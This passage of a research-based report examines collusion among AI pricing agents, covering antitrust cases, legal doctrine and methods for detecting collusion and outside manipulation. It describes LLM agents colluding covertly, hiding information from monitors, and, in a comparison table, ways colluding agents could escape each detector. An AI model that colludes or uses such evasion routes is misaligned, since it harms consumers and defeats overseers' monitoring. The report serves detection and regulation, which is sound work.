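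In November 2025, the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement that included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. It would stop the software from using competitors' non-public data when it recommends rents, though RealPage could still train its models on such data if it was at least 12 months old. The company would also have to change features that limited price cuts or aligned competing landlords' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement required a judge's approval, and it would not establish that the allegations are true.

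Unlike the attacker, RealPage was known to the landlords, who paid it and supplied it with data. Its software also recommended particular rents, which makes the case more like Hillenbrand and colleagues' dashboard than a manipulated public index. The settlement's main restriction is on non-public data, so it wouldn't affect an attacker who used only public information.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. Among other things, the FTC alleged that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to predict which price increases other online stores would follow. Amazon allegedly raised those prices and kept them high once the other stores had matched them. The alleged scheme involved no shared software, and the FTC estimated that it earned Amazon more than $1 billion.

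Amazon said that Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels. It also said that the project hadn't worked as intended and that the company had abandoned it years earlier. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that the FTC's claims were legally valid enough to proceed, but he did not decide whether its allegations were true. He later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

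If the allegations are correct, Nessie resembles one of Franklin and colleagues' examples, in which competitors' agents respond to a dominant platform's pricing pattern. It would also show that a company can learn from past data which rivals will follow a price increase. But Amazon was a seller, so it could raise a price, observe the response and profit directly. An outsider with nothing to sell would have to find another signal that the sellers' agents follow.

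### When nobody has agreed to anything

The main US law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies to agreements. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". If several shops' agents respond to the same public index without any agreement among the shops, the shops would be hard to convict under this law.

Companies can form an agreement without talking to each other if a third party, or hub, connects them. Lawyers call this hub-and-spoke collusion. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court held that it was enough to show an agreement that the distributors knew they were being invited to act together and then took part. These rules still apply when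 companies use software. Jain and Kiran note that the FTC and the Justice Department warned in March 2024 that hotel companies can't use algorithms to evade antitrust law.

European courts have taken a similar approach. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court could presume that agencies that knew about the message had colluded, unless they had acted to distance themselves from it. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines against a consultancy that had helped run cartels, even though it didn't sell the products.

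All of these third parties communicated with the companies they brought together. An attacker who promises bonuses would also have to communicate, and a seller that accepts a bonus has arguably made an agreement. If the seller knows that its rivals received the same offer, the situation begins to resemble *Interstate Circuit*. Breaking into a system to falsify profits would probably be a computer crime whether or not any sellers colluded, and planting false figures in an index might be fraud. The hardest legal case is a signal that contains no false information and proposes nothing, such as an unusual pattern in a platform's own prices.

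The FTC has a broader power under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair methods of competition and doesn't require an agreement. It used this power in its claim about Project Nessie. But in *Ethyl* (1984), an appeals court rejected an FTC case against companies that had each adopted similar pricing practices independently. The court said the FTC needed evidence of an anticompetitive purpose, or of the lack of a legitimate business reason. An attacker who planted a signal to raise prices would have such a purpose, but the FTC would have to prove it.

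Proposals for new rules have focused on the companies that design or distribute algorithms. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review*, thought it was probably too early to change the law for self-learning algorithms, but that centralised pricing algorithms might already justify legislation. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that algorithms collude only if their designers tune them together for higher joint profits, and proposes making this the test of illegality. On this view, an outsider couldn't induce collusion among independently designed agents. If the view is wrong, the proposed test would miss an attacker who changes only what the algorithms read.

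## How can collusion without messages be detected?

Competition authorities often learn of a cartel because one of its members confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how the truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. Tacit collusion among AI agents leaves no messages to read, and owners who don't know that their agents are colluding can't report it.

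The agents' written reasoning is unreliable evidence of collusion. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) found that some LLM pricing agents wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but didn't retaliate when a rival cut its price. Agents can also collude without writing about it. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that sometimes approved each other's work although they couldn't check it properly. An LLM judge found written signs of collusion in only two of the 229 rounds that the researchers counted as collusive. The researchers aren't sure whether the agents colluded deliberately or just judged the work badly.

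An investigator can instead examine the prices, test how the agents respond to each other, or look inside the models.

### Screening prices and bids

A screen searches records of prices or bids for patterns that cartels tend to leave. Idowu and colleagues report that regulators of wholesale electricity markets look for prices that bunch together and for signs that generators are jointly withholding capacity. In public procurement, researchers have trained classifiers on past cartel cases to recognise firms that take turns winning and unusual distributions of bids. Some classifiers also work in a different jurisdiction, or when only some bidders collude.

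Screens need little access because prices are often public and bidders have to submit their bids anyway. But a flag is only a reason to investigate further. According to Idowu and colleagues, Harrington and Imhof (2022) use patterns in prices and bids to decide where to carry out audits.

If collusion is rare, most flags will be wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 markets collude, and that a screen catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It flags 18 colluding markets and 98 competitive ones, so about 16% of its 116 flags are correct. For at least half of its flags to be correct, the screen could flag no more than about 1.8% of the competitive markets.

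Running the screen every day adds false alarms. If it wrongly flags a competitive market on 1% of days, and each day's errors are independent, it will flag about 97% of competitive markets at least once a year. Rose and colleagues describe a remedy from sequential statistics, though they haven't yet tested it on a large scale. In the simplest version, the monitor starts with a score of 1. Each day it multiplies the score by how much more likely that day's data are under collusion than under competition, and it raises an alarm only if the score reaches 100. In a competitive market, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. If each day's data were twice as likely under collusion as under competition, the alarm would come on the seventh day. The guarantee depends on knowing how likely the data are under competition, which is difficult in a market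 where costs and demand keep changing.

A screen can also correctly detect high prices but misidentify their cause. The bandit algorithms that Douglas and colleagues studied learn to charge high prices without any information that a rival exists. US courts sometimes decide whether similar prices result from an agreement by looking for "plus factors", such as actions against a firm's own interest or efforts to communicate. Douglas and colleagues point out that their agents reach high prices without any of these.

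LLM agents may charge high prices because of how they handle numbers. Tran and Yu multiplied all the amounts in a simulated market by ten, as if the sellers had switched to another currency. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. Agents in any equilibrium, collusive or not, should stay at the same point on this scale. But six of the seven pricing agents they tested moved when the amounts changed. Two agents running on the model Qwen3-8B went from 1.86 to 0.98. Someone who saw only the second figure might have concluded that the two agents had formed a nearly perfect cartel.

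### Would another price have earned more?

A seller in a cartel gives up the profit it could make by undercutting the others. An auditor can therefore look for collusion by calculating whether a seller would have earned more at different prices.

Chassang and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to procurement auctions. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) explains that the auditor has everyone's bids and knows how the auction selects the winner, so it can work out what a firm would have earned if it had changed all its bids by the same percentage. Suppose a firm bids 100 for each of ten contracts, each of which would cost it 80 to fulfil. It wins three, for a profit of 60. If it had bid 98, it would have won eight and earned 144. A competing firm should not keep missing such an opportunity.

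An auditor of online shops may not have their rivals' data. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that examines one seller at a time. It measures calibrated regret, the most that the seller could have gained per round by consistently replacing each price it charged with another:

max over *σ* of (1/*T*) Σ [*u*(*σ*(*pₜ*), *xₜ*) − *u*(*pₜ*, *xₜ*)]

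Here *pₜ* is the price in round *t*, *xₜ* describes how much the seller would have sold at each price given its rivals' prices, and *u* is the seller's profit. The rule *σ* maps each price to its replacement, and the sum runs over all *T* rounds.

If both sellers in the pricing game always set High, each could have earned 15 instead of 10 by switching to Low, so each has a regret of 5. If both always set Low, each has zero regret. The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so it excludes any price war that would have followed. Hartline and colleagues exclude it deliberately because they regard prices as collusive if they make sense only under the threat of retaliation.

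They use calibrated regret because comparing a seller's profit with what the best fixed price would have earned can miss collusion. In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but the second seller charges 0.66. The first seller can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

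The first seller earns about 0.178 per customer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could have earned with the best single price, so it would pass the weaker test. But it could have earned about 0.191 by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, which calibrated regret detects.

The audit allows sellers' prices to move together because they may be responding to the same information, as when hotels in a business district face higher demand during the week. This leaves some room for an attacker with a shared signal. The two agents that used a public coin toss to take turns bidding aggressively for advertising space would have no regret under the audit's definition, because each one's bid is the best reply to the other's. Sellers would fail the audit if a signal led them to set High in the pricing game, because Low earns more in every round.

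The auditor needs a log of the seller's prices, its sales, and the probabilities with which its algorithm chose each price, but not the algorithm itself. The log doesn't include what the seller would have sold at other prices, so the auditor estimates this from rounds in which the algorithm happened to choose them. If the algorithm chooses Low at random in 1% of rounds, the auditor counts each of those rounds as 100.

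The 2024 version requires the algorithm to give every possible price some probability, so a competitive seller that always charges 2.99 would fail. In the 2025 version, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the log for any price the seller never charged. The seller can still pass if its regret is low under this assumption. A seller that always set High would fail, because the auditor could not tell from its log that Low was less profitable.

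Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion. An algorithm that is bad at maximising profit also fails, and so would Douglas and colleagues' bandits if they settled on High. Hartline and colleagues don't think this is a serious problem for a rule that requires sellers to pass, because good algorithms are readily available. They acknowledge that their method may need a lot of data, which makes it better suited to online markets with frequent sales.

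The audit is easier to evade when the auditor knows only a range of plausible costs, because a seller then passes if its regret is low for at least one cost in that range. In the 2024 paper's example with two sellers, the collusive prices are about 0.60 and 0.66. These would be competitive if the sellers' costs were about 0.26 and 0.38 instead of 0.1 and 0.2, so an auditor who considered costs of up to 0.4 plausible would pass both sellers.

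The 2025 paper finds the same weakness in simulations with Q-learning sellers. The sellers' estimated regret was high when the auditor knew their costs precisely, but low when the auditor's range of possible costs extended far beyond the true ones. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each market, and that suppliers of pricing algorithms might have to log the costs their customers enter.

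### Forcing one agent to undercut

A regret audit shows whether a seller could have gained by undercutting its rivals, but not whether they would have punished it, and the threat of punishment sustains a cartel. Tran and Yu test for that threat directly. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories and notes, and force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round. They then let both versions continue and compare them to see how the rival responded to the cut.

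Suppose two sellers each charge 1.81, and researchers force one seller's price down to 1.63 in a copy of the market. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, which is a response of 1. Both versions use the same random draws so that chance doesn't create a difference. This worked well for models Tran and Yu ran themselves, where identical copies agreed in 94–98% of calls. For models they reached through OpenAI's interface, agreement was only 23–45%, so those results were noisier.

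A rival may follow a price cut because that is its most profitable reply, without intending to punish anyone. In this market, a seller that maximises only its current profit matches about 29–44% of a cut. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response and check whether the cut leaves the undercutting agent worse off over the following rounds. If both are true, they call the response enforcement, even if the rival is only following a simple rule.

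The test used two simulated markets. One is the pricing market that Calvano and colleagues used. In the other, traders who know the value of an asset place orders with a market maker, who can't tell them apart from uninformed traders. Large orders move the price against the informed traders, so these traders can earn more if they all order less. With two informed traders, each orders 0.71 units per unit of the asset's value if they compete, and would order 0.53 if they formed a cartel.

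Tran and Yu first checked that the test could detect agents known to punish. Q-learning agents in the pricing market responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the agent that cut first lost money. An LLM that Tran and Yu had told to punish also responded strongly. The Q-learning results support Calvano and colleagues' claim that such agents genuinely collude in this market.

In the trading market, however, Q-learning agents got 86% of the way from the competitive outcome to the cartel outcome without punishment. When one agent traded more, it gained and its rival didn't react. Noise sometimes made large orders look unprofitable, so the agents gave up on them too early. The same kind of algorithm can therefore collude in one market and only appear to collude in another.

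Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train a small LLM, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run with each rival.

| Training | Profit relative to competition | Share of a 10% price cut that the rival matched | Did undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 times | 0% | Yes |
| Against copies of itself | About 1.05 times | 0% | No clear gain or loss |
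| Against a rival that copied its last price | 1.50 times | 0% | Yes |
| Against a rival that often undercut it | 1.49 times | 100% | No |

The last two pairs charged the same high price and earned almost the same profit, but only the last pair enforced that price. The agents trained against a rival that copied their prices had learned not to undercut, because that rival would have matched any cut. They hadn't learned to punish other agents for undercutting, so a newcomer could profit by undercutting them. Screening prices couldn't distinguish the two pairs, and both would fail a regret audit that used accurate costs.

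The enforcement was also fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival, though only narrowly in two of them. Price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the other agent matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money.

None of the LLMs discovered the price war that would have fully deterred the undercutting rival, although it would have been profitable. In each of the nine runs, the agent started a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 chances. When Tran and Yu forced it to fight a price war in a tenth of those cases during training, it learned to do so in all four runs. In three of them, though, it fought mostly in situations like those where they had forced it to. Q-learning agents, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

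The LLMs that Tran and Yu prompted but didn't train further rarely punished rivals for deviating. None of the trading agents did so unless told to. Of the nine pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals, fully matching a rival's 10% price cut. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level.

These results also weaken one earlier piece of evidence for punishment. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment partly from how an agent's price followed its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a short-sighted agent, which had no reason to punish.

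This test can miss collusion too, because agents that punish only large or lasting price cuts could pass a test with a single small one. The investigator also has to copy the market and its agents, which requires their owners' cooperation. If that is impossible, Tran and Yu suggest testing the agents in a simulated replica or comparing price cuts across similar real markets, which would give less precise results.

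Agents might behave differently in a replica if they recognise that it is one. Hartline and colleagues make this objection to simulated tests in general, citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars polluted less during official tests than on the road.

### Measuring whether agents' choices depend on each other

An investigator can also measure how much one agent's choices reveal about another's, usually with mutual information. If two sellers each set High half the time and always match, you can work out one seller's price from the other's, and their mutual information is 1 bit per round. If they choose independently, it is zero.

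The mutual information between two sellers' prices is zero if both set High in every round, because a price that never changes gives no information about the other. A test based on mutual information would therefore miss a stable cartel, and it would wrongly flag competing hotels that all raise their prices on weekdays. Mutual information is more useful for detecting agents that take turns or change their prices when a signal appears. Even then, the investigator has to account for costs and demand that affect all the sellers.

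Whether this kind of dependence counts as collusion is a matter of definition. Rose and colleagues describe a definition by Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) that requires neither secrecy nor intent. A combination of strategies is weakly collusive compared with another if it makes at least two colluders better off and their victims worse off. It is strongly collusive if both combinations are also Nash equilibria. In the repeated pricing game, setting High, backed by the threat of a price war, is strongly collusive compared with always setting Low if the customers count as players and the sellers are patient enough.

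Rose and colleagues object that this definition requires the investigator to know each agent's payoffs, and that LLMs may not have consistent preferences. Their definition is based on harmful actions and requires some communication, which can include observing another agent's past actions. Sellers that watch each other's prices could therefore qualify as colluding without exchanging messages. Agents that respond to the same index but never observe each other would only be coordinating.

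### Looking inside the models

As an LLM processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise activations that tend to accompany a certain behaviour. Rose and colleagues trained probes on conversations among four agents, two of which had private instructions to steer a committee's vote. A probe scores each agent by how much its activations resemble a colluder's. The investigator then combines the scores, for example by taking the highest or comparing the top two with the bottom two.

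Rose and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a probe scores a conversation with collusion higher than one without, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes scored 1.00 on committee discussions from subject areas they hadn't seen in training. In a blackjack game where one agent hid the card count in casual conversation, the best method for each of four models scored at least 0.99. Claude Sonnet read the same conversations after seeing some examples and caught only 11 of 20 colluding pairs.

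The probes were less reliable in unfamiliar situations, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price. When Rose and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of honest conversations, the best method caught 38% of the colluding ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 markets, these rates would give about eight correct flags and ten false ones. A larger share of the flags would be correct than with the screen, but the probes would miss 12 of the 20 colluding markets.

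In a harder test, agents approved each other's work without being told to collude. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. This result matters most for tacit collusion, because the agents had no secret instructions for the probe to detect. An agent that keeps its price high because that has been profitable may have no deceptive thoughts to detect either.

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, look for concepts that two agents share, using a technique by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that translates a model's activations into words it is disposed to say, whether or not it writes them. They used the same benchmark as Rose and colleagues, with agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Just before the agents replied, the technique found words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in 86 of 100 colluding agents.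 It found them in only 33 when Molinari and Bettineschi replaced the agents' instructions with honest ones.

The words can also affect what an agent does. In the blackjack game, one agent had to work out from another's remarks whether the card count was negative, neutral or "hot". When Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the internal representations of "negative" and "hot", the agent misread 57% of negative counts as hot, up from 2%. Swapping random words had no such effect.

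The detection method J-PACT needs no examples of collusion for training. For each concept, it calculates how strongly two agents share the concept and subtracts how strongly they share it with the other agents. Agents *i* and *j* share a concept to the degree √(*zᵢzⱼ*), where *zᵢ* is the concept's weight in agent *i*'s activations.

Suppose the concept "conceal" has a weight of 0.09 in agents A and B, and 0.01 in agents C and D. A and B share it to a degree of 0.09, while each of them shares it with C or D to a degree of √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03. The excess for A and B is 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06. If all four agents had a weight of 0.09, the excess would be zero, so concepts that come from their common task cancel out.

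J-PACT averaged 0.92 across four models on the committee discussions, compared with 0.99 for the trained probes. Its score rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three. In the conversations it flagged, it almost always split the four agents correctly into the colluding pair and the honest pair, but it couldn't identify which pair was colluding. When the agents had different roles and J-PACT had only one reply from each, its score fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

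J-PACT would be hard to use on competing sellers. It requires access to every agent's activations, and all the agents have to run on the same model. It also needs honest agents for comparison. If an attacker induced every seller in a market to collude, they might all share the same concepts, and the excess would disappear. The agents in these tests colluded because of private instructions, so the results don't show whether J-PACT can detect tacit collusion.

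Colluding agents may be harder to catch when they know they are being monitored. According to Rose and colleagues, Das and colleagues (2026) found that probes could still rank conversations by suspicion in this case, but the share of collusion the probes caught at a fixed alarm threshold could fall sharply.

### Choosing and combining methods

| Method | Access needed | Likely false alarms | How colluding agents could escape |
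|---|---|---|---|
| Price or bid screen | Prices or bids | Changes in costs or demand, or agents that misjudge the market | Avoid the patterns it looks for |
| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and price probabilities, and a range of plausible costs | Algorithms that are bad at maximising profit | Price as if their costs were higher |
| Forced undercutting | A copy of the market and its agents | Rivals whose best reply is to follow a cut, if the baseline is wrong | Punish only large or lasting cuts |
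| Mutual information | Each agent's actions | Sellers that respond to the same news | Keep prices constant |
| Activation probe | The models' activations and examples of collusion | Honest behaviour unlike the training examples | Collude in ways unlike the training examples |
| J-PACT | The activations of several agents running on the same model | Honest agents that share a role the others don't have | Include every agent in the collusion |

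An investigator can save effort by starting with a price screen and using a more demanding method only on the markets it flags. In the earlier example, the screen flagged 18 colluding markets and 98 competitive ones. A second test with the same error rates would flag about 16 of those colluding markets but only about ten of the competitive ones, so about 62% of its flags would be correct. Together, the two tests would miss about four of the 20 colluding markets.

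A second test helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If a price screen's false alarms come from learners that settled on high prices by accident, a regret audit is a poor check, because those learners would fail it too. Forcing one agent to undercut is a better check in this case, because a single price cut should have little effect on a rival that can't see it and averages its profits over thousands of rounds.

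## How can an outsider's part in it be detected?

A regulator can show that two pricing agents collude without knowing whether anyone induced them to. Prices alone don't show what the agents would have charged without an outsider, so an investigator has to look for what the outsider changed. No published study appears to have tested a way of doing this in a market, so any tests an investigator might use are proposals inferred from research on related problems.

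### What each power leaves behind

An attacker who plants a signal leaves a pattern in the agents' prices, which follow the signal even though it has no bearing on cost or demand. If the signal is a demand index, an investigator can compare it with the shops' sales. When the index jumps but sales don't, the jump is an error. If prices also rise on those days, the agents may be responding to the index itself, though agents that mistakenly trusted it would do the same.

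An offer of payment leaves a trace even if the attacker never pays. Tracking payments would miss an unpaid offer, so the investigator has to find the offer itself. A smart contract records the offer's terms, its date and any deposit that made it credible. A private offer may survive only in the recipients' logs. If the attacker does pay agents that learn from profit, the payments would appear in their profit data as income that didn't come from sales.

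An outsider's offer can also explain prices that otherwise look irrational. Two sellers that both set High in the pricing game each seem to give up 5 per round by not undercutting. If the investigator finds an offer of 5 to each seller when both set High, the offer makes up the whole difference, and no threat of retaliation is needed to explain the prices. The evidence would be stronger if the sellers went back to Low when the offer expired.

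When an attacker alters an agent's rewards, the profits the agent records differ from those its owner makes. Under Ma and colleagues' rule, they differ only in rounds where an agent strays from the target. Suppose two sellers play 1,000 rounds with altered profits, and each sets Low alone in ten of them. Seller A earns 9,970, but its agent records 10,000, because the attacker reports 7.5 instead of 15 when A undercuts B and 12.5 instead of 2 when B undercuts A. If the owner compares only totals, the 0.3% difference could be a late refund. Checking each round against bank records would reveal 20 large errors, all in rounds when one seller undercut the other.

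### Scrambling the signal

Prices can move with an index that doesn't influence them, because both may respond to demand. Similarly, *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) notes that when agents learn to send messages, a message can carry information without changing what its receiver does. The paper recommends intervening to test whether a message affects the receiver's behavior.

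With help from the shops or their data supplier, an investigator could withhold, delay or shuffle the index in a randomly chosen half of a set of similar markets. The index's effect is the difference between the two halves in how often sellers set High together. The investigator should assign whole markets, not individual sellers, because if only B lost the index, A would still react to B's prices, so A's behaviour would change too.

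Withholding the index is the simplest option, but an LLM agent may notice that an input is missing and change its price for that reason. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, also warns that a fall in rewards after removing a channel is not an adequate measure of what the channel did. Shuffling the index's past values across days keeps the input looking normal. But if every agent gets the same shuffled index, or the same delay, they still share a signal. The investigator can use this to separate two effects:

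| What the agents read | Contains news about demand | Same for all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original index | Yes | Yes |
| One shuffled index for everyone | No | Yes |
| A separately shuffled index for each agent | No | No |

Suppose the index jumps on half of all days, and two sellers set High exactly when they see a jump. They both set High on half of the days if they see the same shuffled index, but on only a quarter if each sees a separately shuffled one, although each seller still sets High half the time.

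That drop would show that the index coordinated the agents' prices, but not that they colluded, since agents that read each jump as a sign of strong demand would produce the same drop. To check for this, the investigator could also give the agents accurate demand figures. If LLM agents still followed the index, they would probably not be using it as a forecast. The investigator would still need to test for collusion itself, for example by forcing one agent to undercut the others.

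In the closest experiment so far, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026, *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*) gave each of two agents half of a calculation and a shared place to store notes, without telling them it was shared. With GPT-6 Astra, both agents found the answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a version that a second researcher built independently. When each agent had a private store that looked identical, no pair succeeded in either version.

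This is good evidence that the agents coordinated through the store. But the task was cooperative, and the researchers ran the conditions one after another instead of in random order. The prompt also mattered almost as much as the sharing. When the researchers removed an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, successes fell from 49 to 1 in the original version and from 47 to 0 in the other. An investigator would have to make sure owners didn't rewrite their agents' prompts during a test.

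### Measuring the signal's influence

Mutual information, which can compare two sellers' prices, can also show how much a signal reveals about a price. For a signal *S* and an agent's price *A*, it is

*I*(*S*; *A*) = Σ *p*(*s*, *a*) × log₂ [*p*(*s*, *a*) / (*p*(*s*) × *p*(*a*))]

Here *p*(*s*, *a*) is the share of rounds with signal *s* and price *a*, *p*(*s*) is the share with signal *s*, and *p*(*a*) is the share with price *a*. The sum runs over all combinations of signal and price. If the price doesn't depend on the signal, *p*(*s*, *a*) equals *p*(*s*) × *p*(*a*), so every logarithm is zero.

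Suppose the signal is a fair coin toss, and two agents set High on heads and Low on tails. Heads and High then occur together in half of the rounds, as do tails and Low. If the choices were unrelated to the coin, each pair would occur in a quarter of the rounds. Each agent's choice therefore shares ½ × log₂ 2 + ½ × log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information with the coin, and the two agents' choices share 1 bit with each other.

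The investigator then shows each agent a separate coin toss instead. All four combinations of the original coin and an agent's price become equally common, so each agent's price shares 0 bits of information with that coin. The agents' prices also share 0 bits with each other. Each price still shares 1 bit with the toss its agent saw, which confirms that the agent is still following the signal.

Detection is easier if you know which signal to test. If each agent follows the coin in 90% of rounds and their mistakes are independent, each shares about 0.53 bits of information with the coin but only about 0.32 bits with another agent.

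Danassis and colleagues used a related measure on their fishing agents. They placed each agent in randomly generated situations, changed only the signal and recorded how the agent's choices changed. Among the settings where the agents had learned to fish sustainably, the signal influenced choices more in those where fish were scarce than in those where they were plentiful. An investigator with copies of pricing agents could test them the same way without disturbing a real market.

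Short records make mutual information look larger than it is. With ten index levels and ten prices, a standard approximation gives an average of about 0.12 bits for 500 rounds of unrelated data. With two of each, it gives about 0.001 bits. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, reduced this bias by sorting agents' guesses into two groups. Riedl also shifted each agent's choices in time and compared the original results with those from the shifted records. Shifting preserves each agent's habits but breaks its alignment with the others.

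Neither correction shows where a real dependence comes from. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) points out that high mutual information can result from direct interaction, common input or a mixture of causes, so researchers need experimental controls.

### Other reasons why prices match

Agents that run on the same model may choose the same prices without a signal. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment in which LLMs kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded different ones, whereas people diverged. The threshold for too much similarity is also hard to set. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that it depends on what you expect independent models to do. Two agents that independently set High on 90% of days match on 82% of days by chance, but two copies of one model might match more often even without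 a signal.

A randomised test has a built-in baseline. If the investigator splits the markets into two halves at random, both should contain about the same mix of models, so any tendency of those models to choose alike cancels out when the halves are compared.

If a shared data vendor sends every shop new cost figures on the morning the index jumps, prices may be following costs instead of the index. The investigator can rule this out by changing only the index in the feed. But if the vendor also sends a forecast calculated from the index, the signal still reaches the agents through the forecast, and the test understates its effect. Reid and colleagues describe taint tracing, which labels each piece of data with its origin and carries the label through every later step. These labels would show which other inputs contain the index or were calculated from it.

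Real changes in demand, such as a festival that raises both the index and prices, can affect markets in either half. Random assignment spreads these changes evenly on average, but in a small test they may fall mostly in one half by chance. If the investigator changes the index in three of six markets, there is a one-in-20 chance that those three would have had the lowest prices anyway. With ten of 20 markets, the chance is less than one in 180,000.

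### When the agents no longer need the signal

Suppose the index jumped once, two patient agents moved to High, and the threat of a price war has kept them there since. Scrambling the index now changes nothing, because neither agent uses it. The mutual information between the index and their prices is also zero, because their prices are constant. An investigator who relied on either test would wrongly conclude that the index played no part in the high prices.

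A better test would restart copies of the agents from a point before prices rose, some with the original index and others with separately shuffled versions. Suppose 70 of 100 pairs reach High with the original index and 10 of 100 do with shuffled versions. If the index never prevents collusion, about 60 of the 70 colluding pairs, or 86%, wouldn't have colluded without it. This would give a probability that the index caused the collusion in the real market, but wouldn't prove that it did. The test also requires complete records of the agents' histories and notes, and access to the same models, which the shops or their suppliers may have replaced.

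Without those records, the investigator could compare markets. If prices rose in several unconnected markets just after the same jump in the index, but not in markets where agents didn't read it, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. A single price rise after a single jump would be much weaker evidence.

### Finding who planted it

Franklin and colleagues call attribution a forensic challenge because an agent's output is hard to trace back to the trap that influenced it. Good logs would help, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording an agent's inputs, its tool use and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions. It makes whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping records consistent across organisations. Competing shops have no such layer, so a marketplace or regulator would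 have to combine their logs.

Several proposals would make it hard to rewrite a log unnoticed. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests a ledger that links entries through hashes, short codes calculated from the data, so that changing an old entry would break the chain. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) adds a cryptographic signature to each tool call and links prompts, tool calls and outcomes in a graph that auditors can follow. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking actions before they are carried out takes only a few milliseconds and also produces tamper-evident records, so such records need not slow agents down much. But these methods protect a figure only after the agent has recorded it, so if an attacker alters a profit figure on its way to the agent, the log preserves the false one.

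The log also has to contain the page the agent received. Franklin and colleagues describe websites that recognise visiting AI agents and show them a different page from the one people see, so an archived copy of the index might look normal. If the agents' logs show a jump in the index that no human visitor saw, an innocent error is much less plausible.

Even an accurate log can make accidental reads look like coordination. In one version of Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, agents running on a small model read values that other agents had written 76 times, across 17 of 50 runs. In 61 of those reads, the agent was looking up its own note, which another agent had overwritten. In a different test, the researchers put the missing values in the shared store themselves, and agents used them in nearly every run. The store didn't show who had written an entry, so its contents alone couldn't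 have exposed an outsider.

Once the investigator has identified the index as the source, the suspects are its publisher, most obviously, and anyone else who could have manipulated its data. Publishers often calculate an index from other people's data, so someone who generated thousands of fake searches for headphones might move a demand index without the publisher knowing.

Proving that someone manipulated a benchmark is difficult even when investigators have the participants' own messages. Libor, once a leading interest-rate benchmark, was an average of banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. Traders asked colleagues to submit estimates that favoured their trading positions, and banks later paid billions of dollars in penalties. But in *United States v. Connolly* (2022), an appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors hadn't proved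 that the submissions were false. The bank might have been able to borrow at those rates. An attacker who publishes an index that involves judgement could similarly choose among defensible values and still make some days recognisable to the agents.

The list of those who gained would be long and would include the shops themselves. Share trades would be more specific evidence. Suppose an investor buys shares in the shops on one day in ten, and bought some on the day before each of six jumps in the shops' prices. If the purchases were unrelated to the jumps, the chance of this would be one in a million. But an investigator who searched the records of 100,000 such investors would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one match by luck.

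An attacker can pass off a planted jump in an ordinary-looking index as one of its usual errors, but this explanation becomes less plausible when the jumps are repeated. If the index normally has a large error on one day in 20, independently of other days, the chance of at least 12 such errors in 60 days is less than one in 25,000. An attacker who has to repeat jumps to teach the agents what they mean may therefore leave much more evidence than one who needs only a single jump to start a lasting price rise.

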